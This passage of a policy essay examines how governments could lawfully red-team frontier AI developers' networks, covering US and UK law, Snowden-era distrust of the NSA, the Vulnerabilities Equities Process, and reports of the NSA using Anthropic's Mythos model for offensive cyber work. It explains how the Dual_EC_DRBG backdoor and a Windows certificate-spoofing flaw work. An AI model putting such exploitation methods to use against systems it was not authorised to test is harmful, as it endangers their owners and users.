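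The agreement can reduce the risk by limiting what the testers open. They can prove they reached a mailbox without reading the mail, for example by leaving a marker. The company can also insist that the testers delete everything they copied, with one of its own employees watching. The Trade Secrets Act also gives some protection because it punishes federal employees who disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, but it does not stop officials from lawfully sharing the information with one another.

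### Who pays for damage

A red team can accidentally corrupt a file or interrupt a costly training run. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue for their losses, including the cost of investigating and restoring a system and the revenue lost while it was down. The losses must usually total at least $5,000 within a year, and the victim has two years to sue. But the victim must show a violation of the Act, so a developer has no claim under it against a team that stayed within its authorisation.

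Suing the government for carelessness is possible but difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims against the United States, but it excludes claims that arise from officials' policy judgements, and a decision about how aggressively to test might well count as one. It also excludes the acts of independent contractors, who might make up part of the testing team. The developer would prefer a written promise that the government will pay for whatever goes wrong. Federal agencies generally cannot give one, because an unlimited indemnity would commit money that Congress has not provided, which the Antideficiency Act forbids.

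Most of the cost of an accident would therefore fall on the developer, unless Congress had set money aside or the agency had agreed to a fixed sum that it could afford. Customers who lost service would also seek compensation from the developer, with whom they have a contract. This gives the developer a strong reason to keep the test away from live training runs, or to ask that it target a copy of the system. A copy would be safer but would leave out some of the forgotten accounts and untidy connections that a real attacker looks for.

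### What a compulsory test would require

All of this assumes that the developer wants the test. Congress has not given the NSA or CISA a general power to attack an unwilling company's network to test its security. The closest power in CISA's statute is a narrow one to issue subpoenas. If the agency finds a vulnerable system that appears to be connected to critical infrastructure and cannot tell who owns it, it may subpoena the information it needs to identify and warn the owner. Each subpoena can cover no more than 20 devices or systems. Given these limits on finding out whom to warn, Congress is very unlikely to have meant to let CISA break into an unwilling company's network.

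A law on compulsory tests would have to say which developers it covers and which agency may attack them. It would also need to give the testers access to systems that belong to cloud hosts, and settle what happens to customers' data and who pays for accidents. If an intelligence or law enforcement agency did the testing, such a law would make the activity "lawfully authorized" and so satisfy the exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If uniformed personnel enforced the duty to accept tests, Congress should also expressly exempt them from the Posse Comitatus Act. The president might have to amend Executive Order 12333, which bars nearly every intelligence agency except the FBI from carrying out physical searches in the United States without consent.

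An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot change the statutes that protect a company's computers. This limit applies to the order of 2 June 2026, which gave the NSA's director a role in designating AI models with advanced cyber capabilities.

The Fourth Amendment would still apply to whatever Congress passed. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner refuses, though they need less evidence than the police would. The Court later allowed inspections without warrants in a few closely regulated industries, and in City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) it listed only four, including mining and the sale of alcohol. AI development does not obviously belong with these. Owners of most other businesses must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, which is a problem for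 a test that depends on surprise. A law could solve this by having a judge approve a testing period of several months, so that the company's lawyers could object without its security staff learning the date.

Nuclear power offers an American precedent. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold mock armed attacks at nuclear power plants at least once every three years. The plants' owners accept them because they cannot operate without a licence from the commission, but a frontier AI developer needs no such licence. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has since January 2025 required selected financial firms to arrange realistic attacks on their own live systems, normally at least every three years. A similar law for AI developers would not force them to admit government hackers, but they would probably hire commercial teams, which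 would again face the problem of imitating an OC5 attacker.

### Tests as a condition of a contract

A government can also make consent to testing a condition of its contracts. The Department of Defense memorandum *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2024) instructed the department's components to include "independent, threat-representative cyber testing" in all contracts for cloud services. Only a certified military red team could do this testing. Commercial firms could carry out ordinary penetration tests but could not replace the military team, whatever the type of cloud service or the sensitivity of the data.

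The memorandum was due to expire on 27 February 2025, by which time the department was supposed to have moved its contents into permanent rules, so it does not prove what contracts require in 2026. It still shows that the Pentagon thought it could make private companies accept attacks by government testers without a new law. To address a problem the inspector general had found in the department's own red-team work, the memorandum also required the organisation that requested a test to send the report to the military's network defence headquarters within 30 days of the briefing.

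For an AI developer, much would depend on which systems the contract opened to testing. The memorandum required contracts to describe an "accreditation boundary", which marks off the systems approved for government work. That boundary might include the chatbot that Pentagon staff use but exclude the research cluster where the next model is being trained. The government could probably lawfully require broader testing, for example of every system that holds a copy of the weights it is paying to use. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so the cloud host would have to accept a matching condition, and a developer that did not need the Pentagon's money could refuse the contract.

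A contract condition can partly replace legislation. It would work best on companies that want government business, and it would give the public no assurance about a developer that sells only to private customers.

### The United Kingdom

British law gives GCHQ a clearer basis for helping a private company. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 sets out the agency's spying and its protective work in the same section. The protective work consists of advice and assistance on cryptography and "other matters relating to the protection of information". At first GCHQ could offer this help to the government, the armed forces and other organisations chosen in a manner the Prime Minister specified. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allowed GCHQ to help other organisations and people too, in Britain or elsewhere, where it considers this appropriate. GCHQ therefore does not need to rely on another agency's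 authority, as the NSA probably would.

Testing whether a thief could reach a company's secrets seems to count as helping to protect information, although the Act does not mention attacks made with the target's consent, and "assistance" could mean something milder. The ordinary meaning of the Act's words supports GCHQ's authority to run such tests more strongly than anything in National Security Directive 42 supports the NSA's.

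GCHQ would still need the company's consent. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime, and access is authorised if someone entitled to control it has agreed. Without that agreement, GCHQ would ordinarily need a warrant to break into a computer in Britain for information, and the law provides warrants for purposes such as national security, not for checking a company's defences. Interception is somewhat easier to arrange than in the United States, because whoever controls a private network can consent to it without anyone committing a crime. The people whose messages the team reads may still be able to sue if there is no other lawful authority.

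British law also contains a power to compel security tests in the telecoms industry. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, the regulator Ofcom can order a company to carry out specified tests or have someone else do them. Parliament could use this power as a model for AI developers, and GCHQ could then offer to do the testing under its existing powers.

The British advantage shrinks when the target is abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American and has data centres in many countries. If a GCHQ team moved from a London office's network to a server in the United States, its statutory function in Britain would not protect it from American hacking law. The team would need authorisation from the American company that controls the server, and it would be sensible to tell the FBI before starting.

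## The Snowden disclosures and technology companies' distrust of the NSA, 2010 to 2020

Even when the law allows a test, a developer has to be willing to let the NSA near its systems. Google apparently was willing in 2010, when it asked the agency for help after a break-in. Three years later Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents, including some that described the agency copying traffic from Google's private cables. Most of the operations he exposed were spying without the companies' cooperation, so they reveal little about how the agency treats a company that asks for its help. But one document suggested that NSA hackers had exploited a defensive programme to weaken the products that companies brought to it, which should worry an AI developer more than the cable taps.

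### Google's request for help

In December 2009 Google discovered that intruders, whom it traced to China, had broken into its network and reached some of its most valuable source code. It announced the attack on 12 January 2010. In *Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks*, Nakashima (2010) reported that Google had approached the NSA soon after the intrusion and that the two were still finalising an agreement. Her unnamed sources said the agency would look for vulnerabilities in Google's hardware and software and help the company judge how sophisticated its attacker was. They also said that the NSA would not see users' searches or emails and that Google would not share proprietary data.

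Harris (2014), in *Google's secret NSA alliance*, gives a fuller account, also based largely on unnamed officials. He describes a "cooperative research and development agreement", a contract that lets a company and a government agency develop technology together and keep the results private. A New York Times report that IAPP (2010) summarised uses the same term. Harris writes that Google agreed to supply information about traffic on its networks in return for intelligence about foreign hackers, which is more than Nakashima's sources admitted.

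He also infers that the two built a device or technique for detecting intrusions, partly because an NSA spokeswoman had mentioned "tailored solutions". This is weak evidence, because her full sentence was about solutions for the Defense Department and other national security customers. She may have been describing the agency's ordinary work for the government.

If Harris is right about the type of contract, an AI developer might be able to get the NSA's help without going through CISA. But these agreements are meant for joint research, and inspecting a product is much less intrusive than breaking into a live network. Neither account suggests that the NSA attacked Google to test its defences.

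The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the NSA's records on 4 February 2010. EPIC (2011) said that such an agreement could reveal that the NSA was developing technical standards that would make surveillance easier. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any records. A district judge upheld the refusal in July 2011, and an appeals court agreed in May 2012. Brown (2012), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, wrote for the court that any relationship between the NSA and a private company was an "activity" that the agency could lawfully keep secret, whichever side made contact first. She added that companies might hesitate to contact the NSA if a records request could expose them.

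The ruling helps a developer that wants to keep a test secret, but it may also keep customers and the public from ever learning what the developer agreed to.

Some people already distrusted the NSA. Nakashima noted that companies doubted the government's ability to keep their secrets, and German (2010), in *Cybersecurity is Not Your Gig, NSA!*, objected on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union that the NSA was mainly a spy agency. James Lewis, a security scholar in Washington, saw nothing odd in the arrangement and told the New York Times that people often asked the NSA to look at their code.

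### Taps on the links between data centres

The NSA could already get data from Google legally through PRISM, a court-approved programme for collecting foreigners' communications from American internet companies. Gellman and Poitras (2013) revealed the programme in *Google, Facebook, Apple, Yahoo deny giving NSA direct access to servers*. They initially reported that the agency was tapping directly into the companies' servers. The companies denied this, and the reporters acknowledged that the NSA employee who wrote the leaked slides about PRISM might have been imprecise.

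A second programme, MUSCULAR, ran without the companies' knowledge. Google and Yahoo copied users' data between data centres on several continents, over cables that they owned or leased and thought were private. *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013) reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying entire data flows from these links. GCHQ held three to five days of traffic in a temporary store. NSA tools then decoded the companies' internal data formats and filtered out unwanted material, such as the pages Google had gathered for its search engine. An internal accounting from January 2013 counted 181,280,466 new records sent back in 30 days. On one slide, someone had drawn a smiley face beside the point where Google removed its encryption.

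The reporters had to infer how the agencies got in. Gellman told PBS that he did not know where the tap was or exactly how it worked. His evidence, besides the agencies' own claims, was that they had seen data that existed only inside the companies' private networks. This is strong evidence that the agencies had access to the links, but not that anyone had broken into a data centre.

The official replies mostly avoided the question. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, had not read the article when an interviewer asked him about it on stage. According to Reason, he replied that the agency had no access to Google's or Yahoo's servers, although the article was about cables. IEEE Spectrum noted that an NSA spokeswoman later declined to tell reporters whether the agency had infiltrated the links. The agency did deny using Executive Order 12333 to get around the surveillance statutes,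 in a statement that Techdirt's *NSA Issues Non-Denial Denial Of Infiltrating Google & Yahoo's Networks* (2013) reproduced. The next day, NSA (2013) accused the press of misstating facts but confirmed that it collected foreign targets' communications "irrespective of the provider that carries them".

The agency therefore held that it could legitimately look for foreigners' messages on an American company's network abroad. A developer with overseas data centres has to consider this before it accepts a test. The NSA had needed custom tools to make sense of Google's internal traffic, and a red team's report would contain knowledge that makes such tools easier to build.

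### Weakened encryption

In September 2013, Ball, Borger and colleagues described a long NSA campaign against encryption as part of a joint investigation by the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica. The agency was spending more than $250 million a year on a project to influence the design of commercial products and make them "exploitable". The Snowden documents did not identify the companies involved.

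The most damaging passage for anyone considering an invited test concerned the NSA's Commercial Solutions Center, which invited makers of security products to present them for review, with the stated aim of improving American cybersecurity. A top-secret document suggested that the agency's hacking division used the same programme to develop relationships with particular companies and insert vulnerabilities into their products. The published account leaves open how often this happened and whether the companies agreed. Harris likewise writes that companies showed their designs to the NSA so that it could look for flaws and, in some cases, install back doors, but he gives no example that an outsider could check.

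The investigation also cited NSA memos in which the agency boasted of becoming the "sole editor" of one encryption standard and appeared to confirm that it had engineered a weakness in it. The suspect algorithm was Dual_EC_DRBG, which generates random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in 2006, and two Microsoft cryptographers publicly identified the weakness in 2007.

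The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve with a rule for adding its points together. At each step, it uses a secret number, s, to compute sQ, which gives the output, and sP, which gives the next secret number. P and Q are public, but finding a number e such that P = eQ should be practically impossible for anyone who didn't choose the points. Someone who knows e can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by e. Since e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, this reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. The standard version drops 16 bits from each output, so an attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

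The mathematics proves that whoever chose the standard's points could have built in a back door, but not that the NSA kept e, which nobody has publicly produced. Still, the leaked memos make a deliberate back door the most plausible explanation.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that it was no surprise that spies tried to overcome their adversaries' encryption, but it did not address the charge that the NSA had weakened encryption for everyone. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, came closer to an apology in 2015. He called the agency's failure to drop support for the algorithm after 2007 "regrettable", but did not admit that the NSA had planted a back door.

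NIST withdrew the algorithm in April 2014. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) quotes NIST's explanation, which cited its own evaluation and a "lack of public confidence". In July, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recommended that NIST hire more experts so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. An AI developer should likewise hire enough experts to assess its testers' advice, because a company that cannot understand what its testers are doing cannot tell whether a recommended repair makes it safer.

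### Hardware intercepted in transit

In December 2013 Der Spiegel reported that the NSA sometimes diverted computer equipment on its way to a target. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published more detail in May 2014, including an internal NSA report from June 2010. Agency staff opened parcels of servers and routers at a secret location, installed surveillance implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on to the customer. A photograph showed people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, the American maker of network equipment.

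Many readers suspected that Cisco had helped, but the report contained no evidence of this, and an agency can intercept equipment in transit without the maker's knowledge. Ball and colleagues described a different case, in which an American manufacturer agreed to put a back door into equipment that a foreign target had ordered. The NSA declined to discuss particular operations and repeated that it pursued only valid foreign intelligence targets.

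The interception of hardware shipments matters to AI developers mainly as an example of what a capable state can do. A hostile intelligence service could tamper with a shipment of AI servers in the same way, and a test that begins after the machines are installed would probably miss the tampering.

### How the companies responded

Google began encrypting the links between its data centres before the article on MUSCULAR appeared. In September 2013 Eric Grosse, its vice president for security engineering, called the work "an arms race" and ranked government agencies among the most skilled players. Yahoo finished encrypting its own links by the end of March 2014, and Microsoft promised to do the same by the end of that year. These projects were expensive, so they are better evidence of distrust than press statements.

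Google said it was outraged, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*. *How we know the NSA had access to internal Google and Yahoo* (2013) reprinted a post in which Mike Hearn, a member of Google's security team, swore at the people who had made the slides. He explained that he and his colleagues had designed the system to keep criminals out. Engineers like Hearn would have to work with government testers, and they would not become cooperative just because their chief executive had signed an agreement.

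Brad Smith, Microsoft's general counsel, wrote in December 2013 that government snooping might now count as an "advanced persistent threat", a term security firms normally used for state hackers from countries such as China. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama about the interceptions, and the company later began sending some equipment to decoy addresses to hide the real customer's identity.

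In their lawsuits, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the secret surveillance court for permission to publish how many orders for data they received. In January 2014 the government agreed to let them publish the numbers in broad ranges. The lawsuits concerned these compulsory orders and did not challenge the cable taps.

Companies also had a commercial reason to avoid working with the NSA. When the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed its members in July 2013, 10 per cent of those outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider, and 56 per cent said they were less likely to use one. The respondents had chosen to answer a survey about Snowden, so the figures probably exaggerate the loss of business. Still, even an executive who trusted the NSA might have turned down its help for fear of what foreign customers would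 think.

### Separating the NSA's defenders, or merging them

President Obama appointed five outside advisers to review surveillance policy, among them Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. In December 2013 this Review Group recommended making the NSA's defensive Information Assurance Directorate, which included the Eligible Receiver red team, a separate agency within the Defense Department.

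The Review Group saw a conflict of interest, because people who have found a way into a system may not want anyone to repair it. It also argued that managers notice successful spying more readily than years of quiet defensive work. The experts it had consulted did not trust the NSA to put defence first, so the group thought a separate agency would improve relations with private companies. The group accepted that attackers and defenders learn from each other, but thought they could do so across two organisations.

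The President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies reported in December 2013 that it knew of no vulnerability the government had created in generally available commercial software that exposed users to criminals or foreign governments. This offers some reassurance about back doors, since the group had access to classified information, but the statement does not cover specialised products or equipment altered for a single customer.

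Obama did not adopt the proposal, and in February 2016 the NSA instead announced a reorganisation, called NSA21, that merged its defensive directorate with the one responsible for spying. Admiral Michael Rogers, the new director, argued that the two relied on similar skills and worked on the same networks and technologies, and complained of "walls of granite" between them. Defenders who know how foreign hackers operate can recognise them sooner, and can use what attackers know about weak points to fix them.

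Critics replied that a company reporting a flaw to the NSA's defenders might now also be telling the agency's hackers. The fear was reasonable, but the merger probably changed less than they thought. If the document about the Commercial Solutions Center was accurate, the hacking division could already exploit a defensive programme before the merger. Only a separate defensive agency, as the Review Group had proposed, would have protected companies much better.

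On testing AI developers, Rogers had a point, because the agency's knowledge of how leading states attack was on its spying side. The merger made the NSA a more capable tester but also gave companies another reason not to let it into their systems.

### Attempts to rebuild trust

In July 2019 Rogers's successor, General Paul Nakasone, announced a new Cybersecurity Directorate, which began work on 1 October under Anne Neuberger. This gave the defensive mission a visible leader again, though the directorate remained inside the NSA and drew on its foreign intelligence. Its main task was to protect national security systems and the companies that supply the military. In January 2020 the NSA publicly took credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft, though it usually said nothing about the vulnerabilities it disclosed or kept.

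The NSA founded its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020. The centre works with companies in unclassified offices outside the agency's fenced headquarters at Fort Meade, so visitors don't need a security clearance to talk to its analysts. It offers defence contractors free security services and exchanges information about foreign hackers with them and with the technology firms that serve them. Companies join voluntarily and can do so without giving NSA staff unrestricted access to their networks.

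### Whether the distrust lasted

The American public never turned decisively against the NSA. In Pew Research Center surveys, 54 per cent of Americans viewed the agency favourably in October 2013 and 51 per cent in early 2015. These polls are weak evidence of the views of engineers or foreign customers, who had more reason to object.

Cryptographers stayed suspicious of the NSA for longer. The agency asked the International Organization for Standardization to adopt two of its encryption methods, Simon and Speck. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from several US allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were resisting. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said "I don't trust the designers" and cited Snowden's documents. In 2018 the organisation rejected the methods for its main standard on lightweight encryption but accepted them for a narrower standard on radio tags. Some delegates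 also had technical objections, but the methods would probably have met less resistance if a less distrusted body had designed them.

Companies' actions after 2020 are the best evidence that the distrust faded. The NSA counted more than 300 partners in its collaboration centre by the end of 2022. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Nakasone, who had retired as NSA director that February, to its board and its safety and security committee. Snowden denounced the appointment, but OpenAI evidently valued Nakasone's expertise enough to accept the criticism.

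However, sharing information about foreign hackers is much easier for a company to accept than an attack on its own network. A company can check a warning from the NSA before acting on it, and it can leave the collaboration centre at any time. If it lets NSA hackers in, it may never be sure that they have left nothing behind. The centre's growth therefore shows that many companies will take the agency's help, as Google was apparently already willing to do in 2010, but not that they would let the agency attack them. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 gave AI developers a new reason to hesitate.

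## Agencies' conflict between disclosing and exploiting vulnerabilities, 2010 to 2026

A government team that finds an unknown flaw while testing an AI developer may want to leave it unrepaired, so that the agency can spy on a foreign ministry that runs the same software. The United States settles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The written policy favours disclosure, but outsiders cannot check how often the agencies disclose, and a company that had agreed to a test would have no part in the decision. A developer would be safer if it recorded the whole test and kept the right to report any flaws found.

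### How the review works

American agencies have exploited software flaws since at least the 1990s but had no common process for deciding what to do with them until 2010, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. Before that, the NSA weighed its own discoveries internally. The Trump administration published a charter for the process in November 2017. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question*, a doctoral dissertation by Polley (2022), examines the charter step by step and includes interviews with people who knew the process.

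A flaw qualifies for review if it is new to the government and not publicly known. It counts as publicly known if the maker of the product is aware of it. The agency that found the flaw sends a secretariat a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. The NSA is the secretariat unless the White House official in charge chooses another agency.

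The secretariat has one business day to alert the permanent members of the Equities Review Board. These are the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The members have five business days to claim an interest in the flaw and to accept or dispute the recommendation. If they disagree, their experts get another seven to reach a compromise. After that the question goes to the board, which meets monthly and can vote. An agency that loses the vote has five business days to contest the result before the National Security Council or one of its committees.

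If the decision is to disclose, the charter sets a target of seven business days for telling the maker. A maker could hear within about three weeks if every agency agreed at once, but a dispute that needed the board could take two months, and an appeal to the White House would take longer. The board reviews any flaws it has kept secret each year.

The board weighs four kinds of interest. For defence, it considers how widely people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, how much harm an attack could do and how many users would install a patch. For intelligence and police work, it considers how valuable the flaw is, whether another method would work as well and whether disclosure would expose sources. It also considers how the government's relations with industry and with foreign partners would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out. The default is to disclose unless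 there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Polley concluded that the process represents the government's interests well but those of companies and consumers poorly.

The board can also take steps short of full disclosure. It can give selected organisations protective advice without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or inform the maker indirectly.

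### Whether a flaw found in a test would qualify

The public part of the charter doesn't exempt flaws that an agency finds with a company's consent. But most of what a red team finds would fall outside the process. The charter excludes badly configured equipment and the misuse of ordinary features, and a weak password or a forgotten copy of the weights isn't a flaw in a product. The agency could report these to the developer without seeking approval.

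A genuine flaw in the developer's own software stops qualifying for submission as soon as a tester shows it to the company's engineers, because the maker then knows about it. If another company wrote the software, the flaw still qualifies until someone tells that company. An agency that wanted to keep its options open would submit the flaw before briefing the developer, but the developer would want the briefing first.

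The charter also lets agencies withhold flaws from the normal review because of partner agreements or sensitive operations, with details in a classified annex. In these cases the agency keeps its own record and reports directly to the board's chair. A test agreement might count as a partner agreement. If so, a confidentiality clause written to protect the developer could take the flaw out of review and let the agency keep it without hearing from Commerce or Homeland Security. The developer's lawyers should limit any such clause to the company's own information.

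Even if a flaw clearly qualified, a developer could not force an agency to submit it. Polley found that the charter was unenforceable because no executive order or national security memorandum backed it.

### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In August 2016 the researcher Jason Healey asked an audience of hackers how many unknown flaws the NSA held. Most guessed hundreds. Fortune (2016) reported that Healey estimated dozens, based on interviews, public documents and budget figures. That same month a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's tools. It released a sample of files labelled "Firewall" and demanded a million bitcoin, then worth about $580 million, for the rest, according to eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?*. People suspected a link to Russia, but public evidence has not established who the group was.

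The sample contained attacks on firewalls that companies were still using. One worked on products that Cisco had stopped selling in 2009. Schneier (2016) argued in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the flaws would have been fixed years earlier if the NSA had warned American companies as it had promised. The Obama administration had said in 2014 that the NSA must disclose flaws in common software unless they had a clear national security or law enforcement use. That exception is so broad that the NSA may have kept the flaws secret without violating the policy.

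The group's most damaging leak came in April 2017, when it published EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch in March, a month before the leak. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting around a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. The NotPetya malware, which also exploited the flaw, followed in June.

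WannaCry struck two months after the patch was released, so slow updating was partly to blame for the damage. But disclosing the flaw five years earlier would have given hospitals far longer to update or replace their machines. The Trump administration published the VEP charter that November, and Dark Reading (2017) described it as a response to demands for openness that had grown since the leak.

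The leak should worry even an AI developer that trusts the NSA's intentions. The agency would have to store its red team's report, which would list the ways into the developer's network, and it could lose that report as it lost its own most valuable tools.

### How long a secret flaw stays secret

Keeping a flaw secret is easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and the tools that exploited them. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years between its private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted about a decade or more (The Intercept, 2017). After a year, someone else had found and published about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given stockpile.

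At 5.7 per cent a year, the chance that an outsider will publish a given flaw is about one in 18, but the chance of losing at least one flaw from a stockpile is higher. If Healey's "dozens" meant 24 flaws, and the chances were independent, the chance that an outsider would publish at least one within a year would be 1 − 0.943²⁴, or about three in four.

These figures support the agencies' case less strongly than they appear to. The collection came from an unnamed source, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the collection was small and possibly unusual. The study also counted only flaws that became public. A Chinese intelligence service that found the same flaw would keep it secret, so the 5.7 per cent figure excludes the discoveries that matter most to an AI developer. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated from bug reports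 for browsers and Android that people independently rediscovered 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year.

The rate of rediscovery is probably higher now, because AI models can search the same code for many people at once. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that through most of 2025 researchers credited AI with finding flaws in single or double digits. In February 2026 one Anthropic model found more than 500 in open-source software, and its successor Claude Mythos found thousands of serious ones. Google's count of all newly published flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). As far as anyone can tell, few of these flaws are also in secret government stockpiles, so the new rate of rediscovery remains a guess. Repairs are much slower than discovery. Infosecurity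 Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that by July, more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with defenders had produced only 126 published entries in the standard catalogue of flaws. Some of the rest may have been duplicates or false alarms, and cloud companies often fix their own systems without publishing an entry.

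### What the agencies have disclosed

The best-known example of disclosure is the Windows flaw that the NSA reported to Microsoft before January 2020. Windows checks whether a website or program is genuine using a digital certificate, which a trusted authority signs with a secret number, *d*. The authority publishes *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a standard point on an elliptic curve, and *d* is practically impossible to calculate from *Q* and *G*. Windows 10 compared *Q* with its list of trusted authorities but did not check that the certificate used the standard *G*. An attacker could therefore pick a number *d′*, calculate a point *G′* such that *Q* = *d′G′*, and sign certificates as the authority. The attacker could even choose *d′* = 1, which makes *G′* equal to *Q*.

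Microsoft said it had seen no attacks using the flaw. The NSA probably found this flaw easier to disclose than most, since the Pentagon itself relied on Windows 10 and any hostile intelligence service could have exploited the flaw against it. We also can't infer much about the agency's habits from a single case that it chose to publicise.

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review, but did not say how long it had used them first. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the agencies had reconsidered, so the yearly review sometimes leads agencies to disclose flaws they had previously withheld.

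The number of flaws submitted for review is secret, so nobody outside the government can calculate what share of them the 39 disclosed flaws represent. By law, the intelligence committees in Congress receive the number submitted and the number excluded from review. The law also requires a public count of how many disclosed flaws the makers repaired, but ODNI reported that the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. Zetter noted in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the government should have produced public reports going back to 2018 but had released only the one covering 2023.

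### A worked example

Suppose an NSA team tests an AI developer and finds an unknown flaw in its inference server, the software that loads a trained model and answers users' requests. The flaw lets an outsider download the model's weights. The server is popular open-source software, and a foreign defence ministry and a Chinese AI company also run it. This example is realistic, since Help Net Security counts 212 flaws published in 2026 in software of this kind. Nearly a quarter involved interfaces that did not check who was calling or servers that an attacker could trick into making requests for him. Such flaws can let an attacker extract saved copies of a model.

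The team submits the flaw for review. If the agencies followed the pattern OODA Loop describes, Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security would probably want to tell the software's maintainers, while Defense and the intelligence agencies would lean towards keeping it secret.

If the board discloses the flaw, the maintainers repair it and the update protects everyone who installs it, including the foreign ministry. The developer gains a great deal, and the NSA loses a way into two targets. Users who update slowly are worse off for a while, because attackers study the repair to find the flaw. Google's researchers found that one group began exploiting a flaw in remote-access software within four days of its publication in 2026, and five more groups followed within a week.

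If the board keeps the flaw and nobody tells the developer, the NSA can keep using it. The developer is no more vulnerable to theft than before the test, but it now has false confidence and may put a more valuable model on the same server. Every other user of the flawed product also remains exposed. The board may conclude from RAND's low estimate of rediscovery that waiting carries little risk, but nobody has measured the risk that most worries the developer, which is that a hostile state will find the flaw and keep it secret.

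The board could also give a workaround to the developer alone. The agency might advise the developer to put the server behind a gateway that rejects certain unusual requests, without explaining why. This would protect the American weights and preserve access to the foreign targets, so it would appeal to agencies on both sides of the argument. Other developers, hospitals and banks that run the same software would remain vulnerable, and none of them has a vote. This seems the most likely outcome when a flaw is valuable.

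But the secret might not last, because an engineer who has to block one odd kind of request will wonder what it does and, with an AI model's help, might find the flaw in an afternoon. He would then have to choose between warning the maintainers and keeping to the test agreement. If foreign customers later discovered that the developer had protected itself and stayed silent, they would have good reason to leave.

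### The developer as a source of intelligence

An intelligence agency may be more interested in the developer's own systems than in any flaw in its servers, because foreign officials and engineers tell chatbots about their work and the developer may keep records of those conversations. American agencies may already be able to demand some of these records, as they demanded other communications from internet companies under PRISM, but the company would learn from the order what the government wants. What a team learned in a test could help an agency collect the conversations secretly overseas, as the NSA collected data by tapping Google's cables, though no published case shows an agency misusing a test in this way.

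The developer's models are also hacking tools. Anthropic initially limited Mythos to about 40 organisations because of its offensive abilities. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model, though it was unclear for what purpose. Other organisations were mostly using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations". According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the newspaper also reported that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and guide its use. A person close to the arrangement said that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would not confirm or deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

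The phrase "offensive cyber operations" overstates the evidence. According to TechSpot, it is unclear whether anyone has used Mythos in an active campaign or whether the engineers are helping with live hacking. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes the agency using the model first on its own systems, then to test Microsoft's, and more recently beginning to explore offensive uses. The NSA very probably has the model and wants to attack with it, but whether it has done so is unknown.

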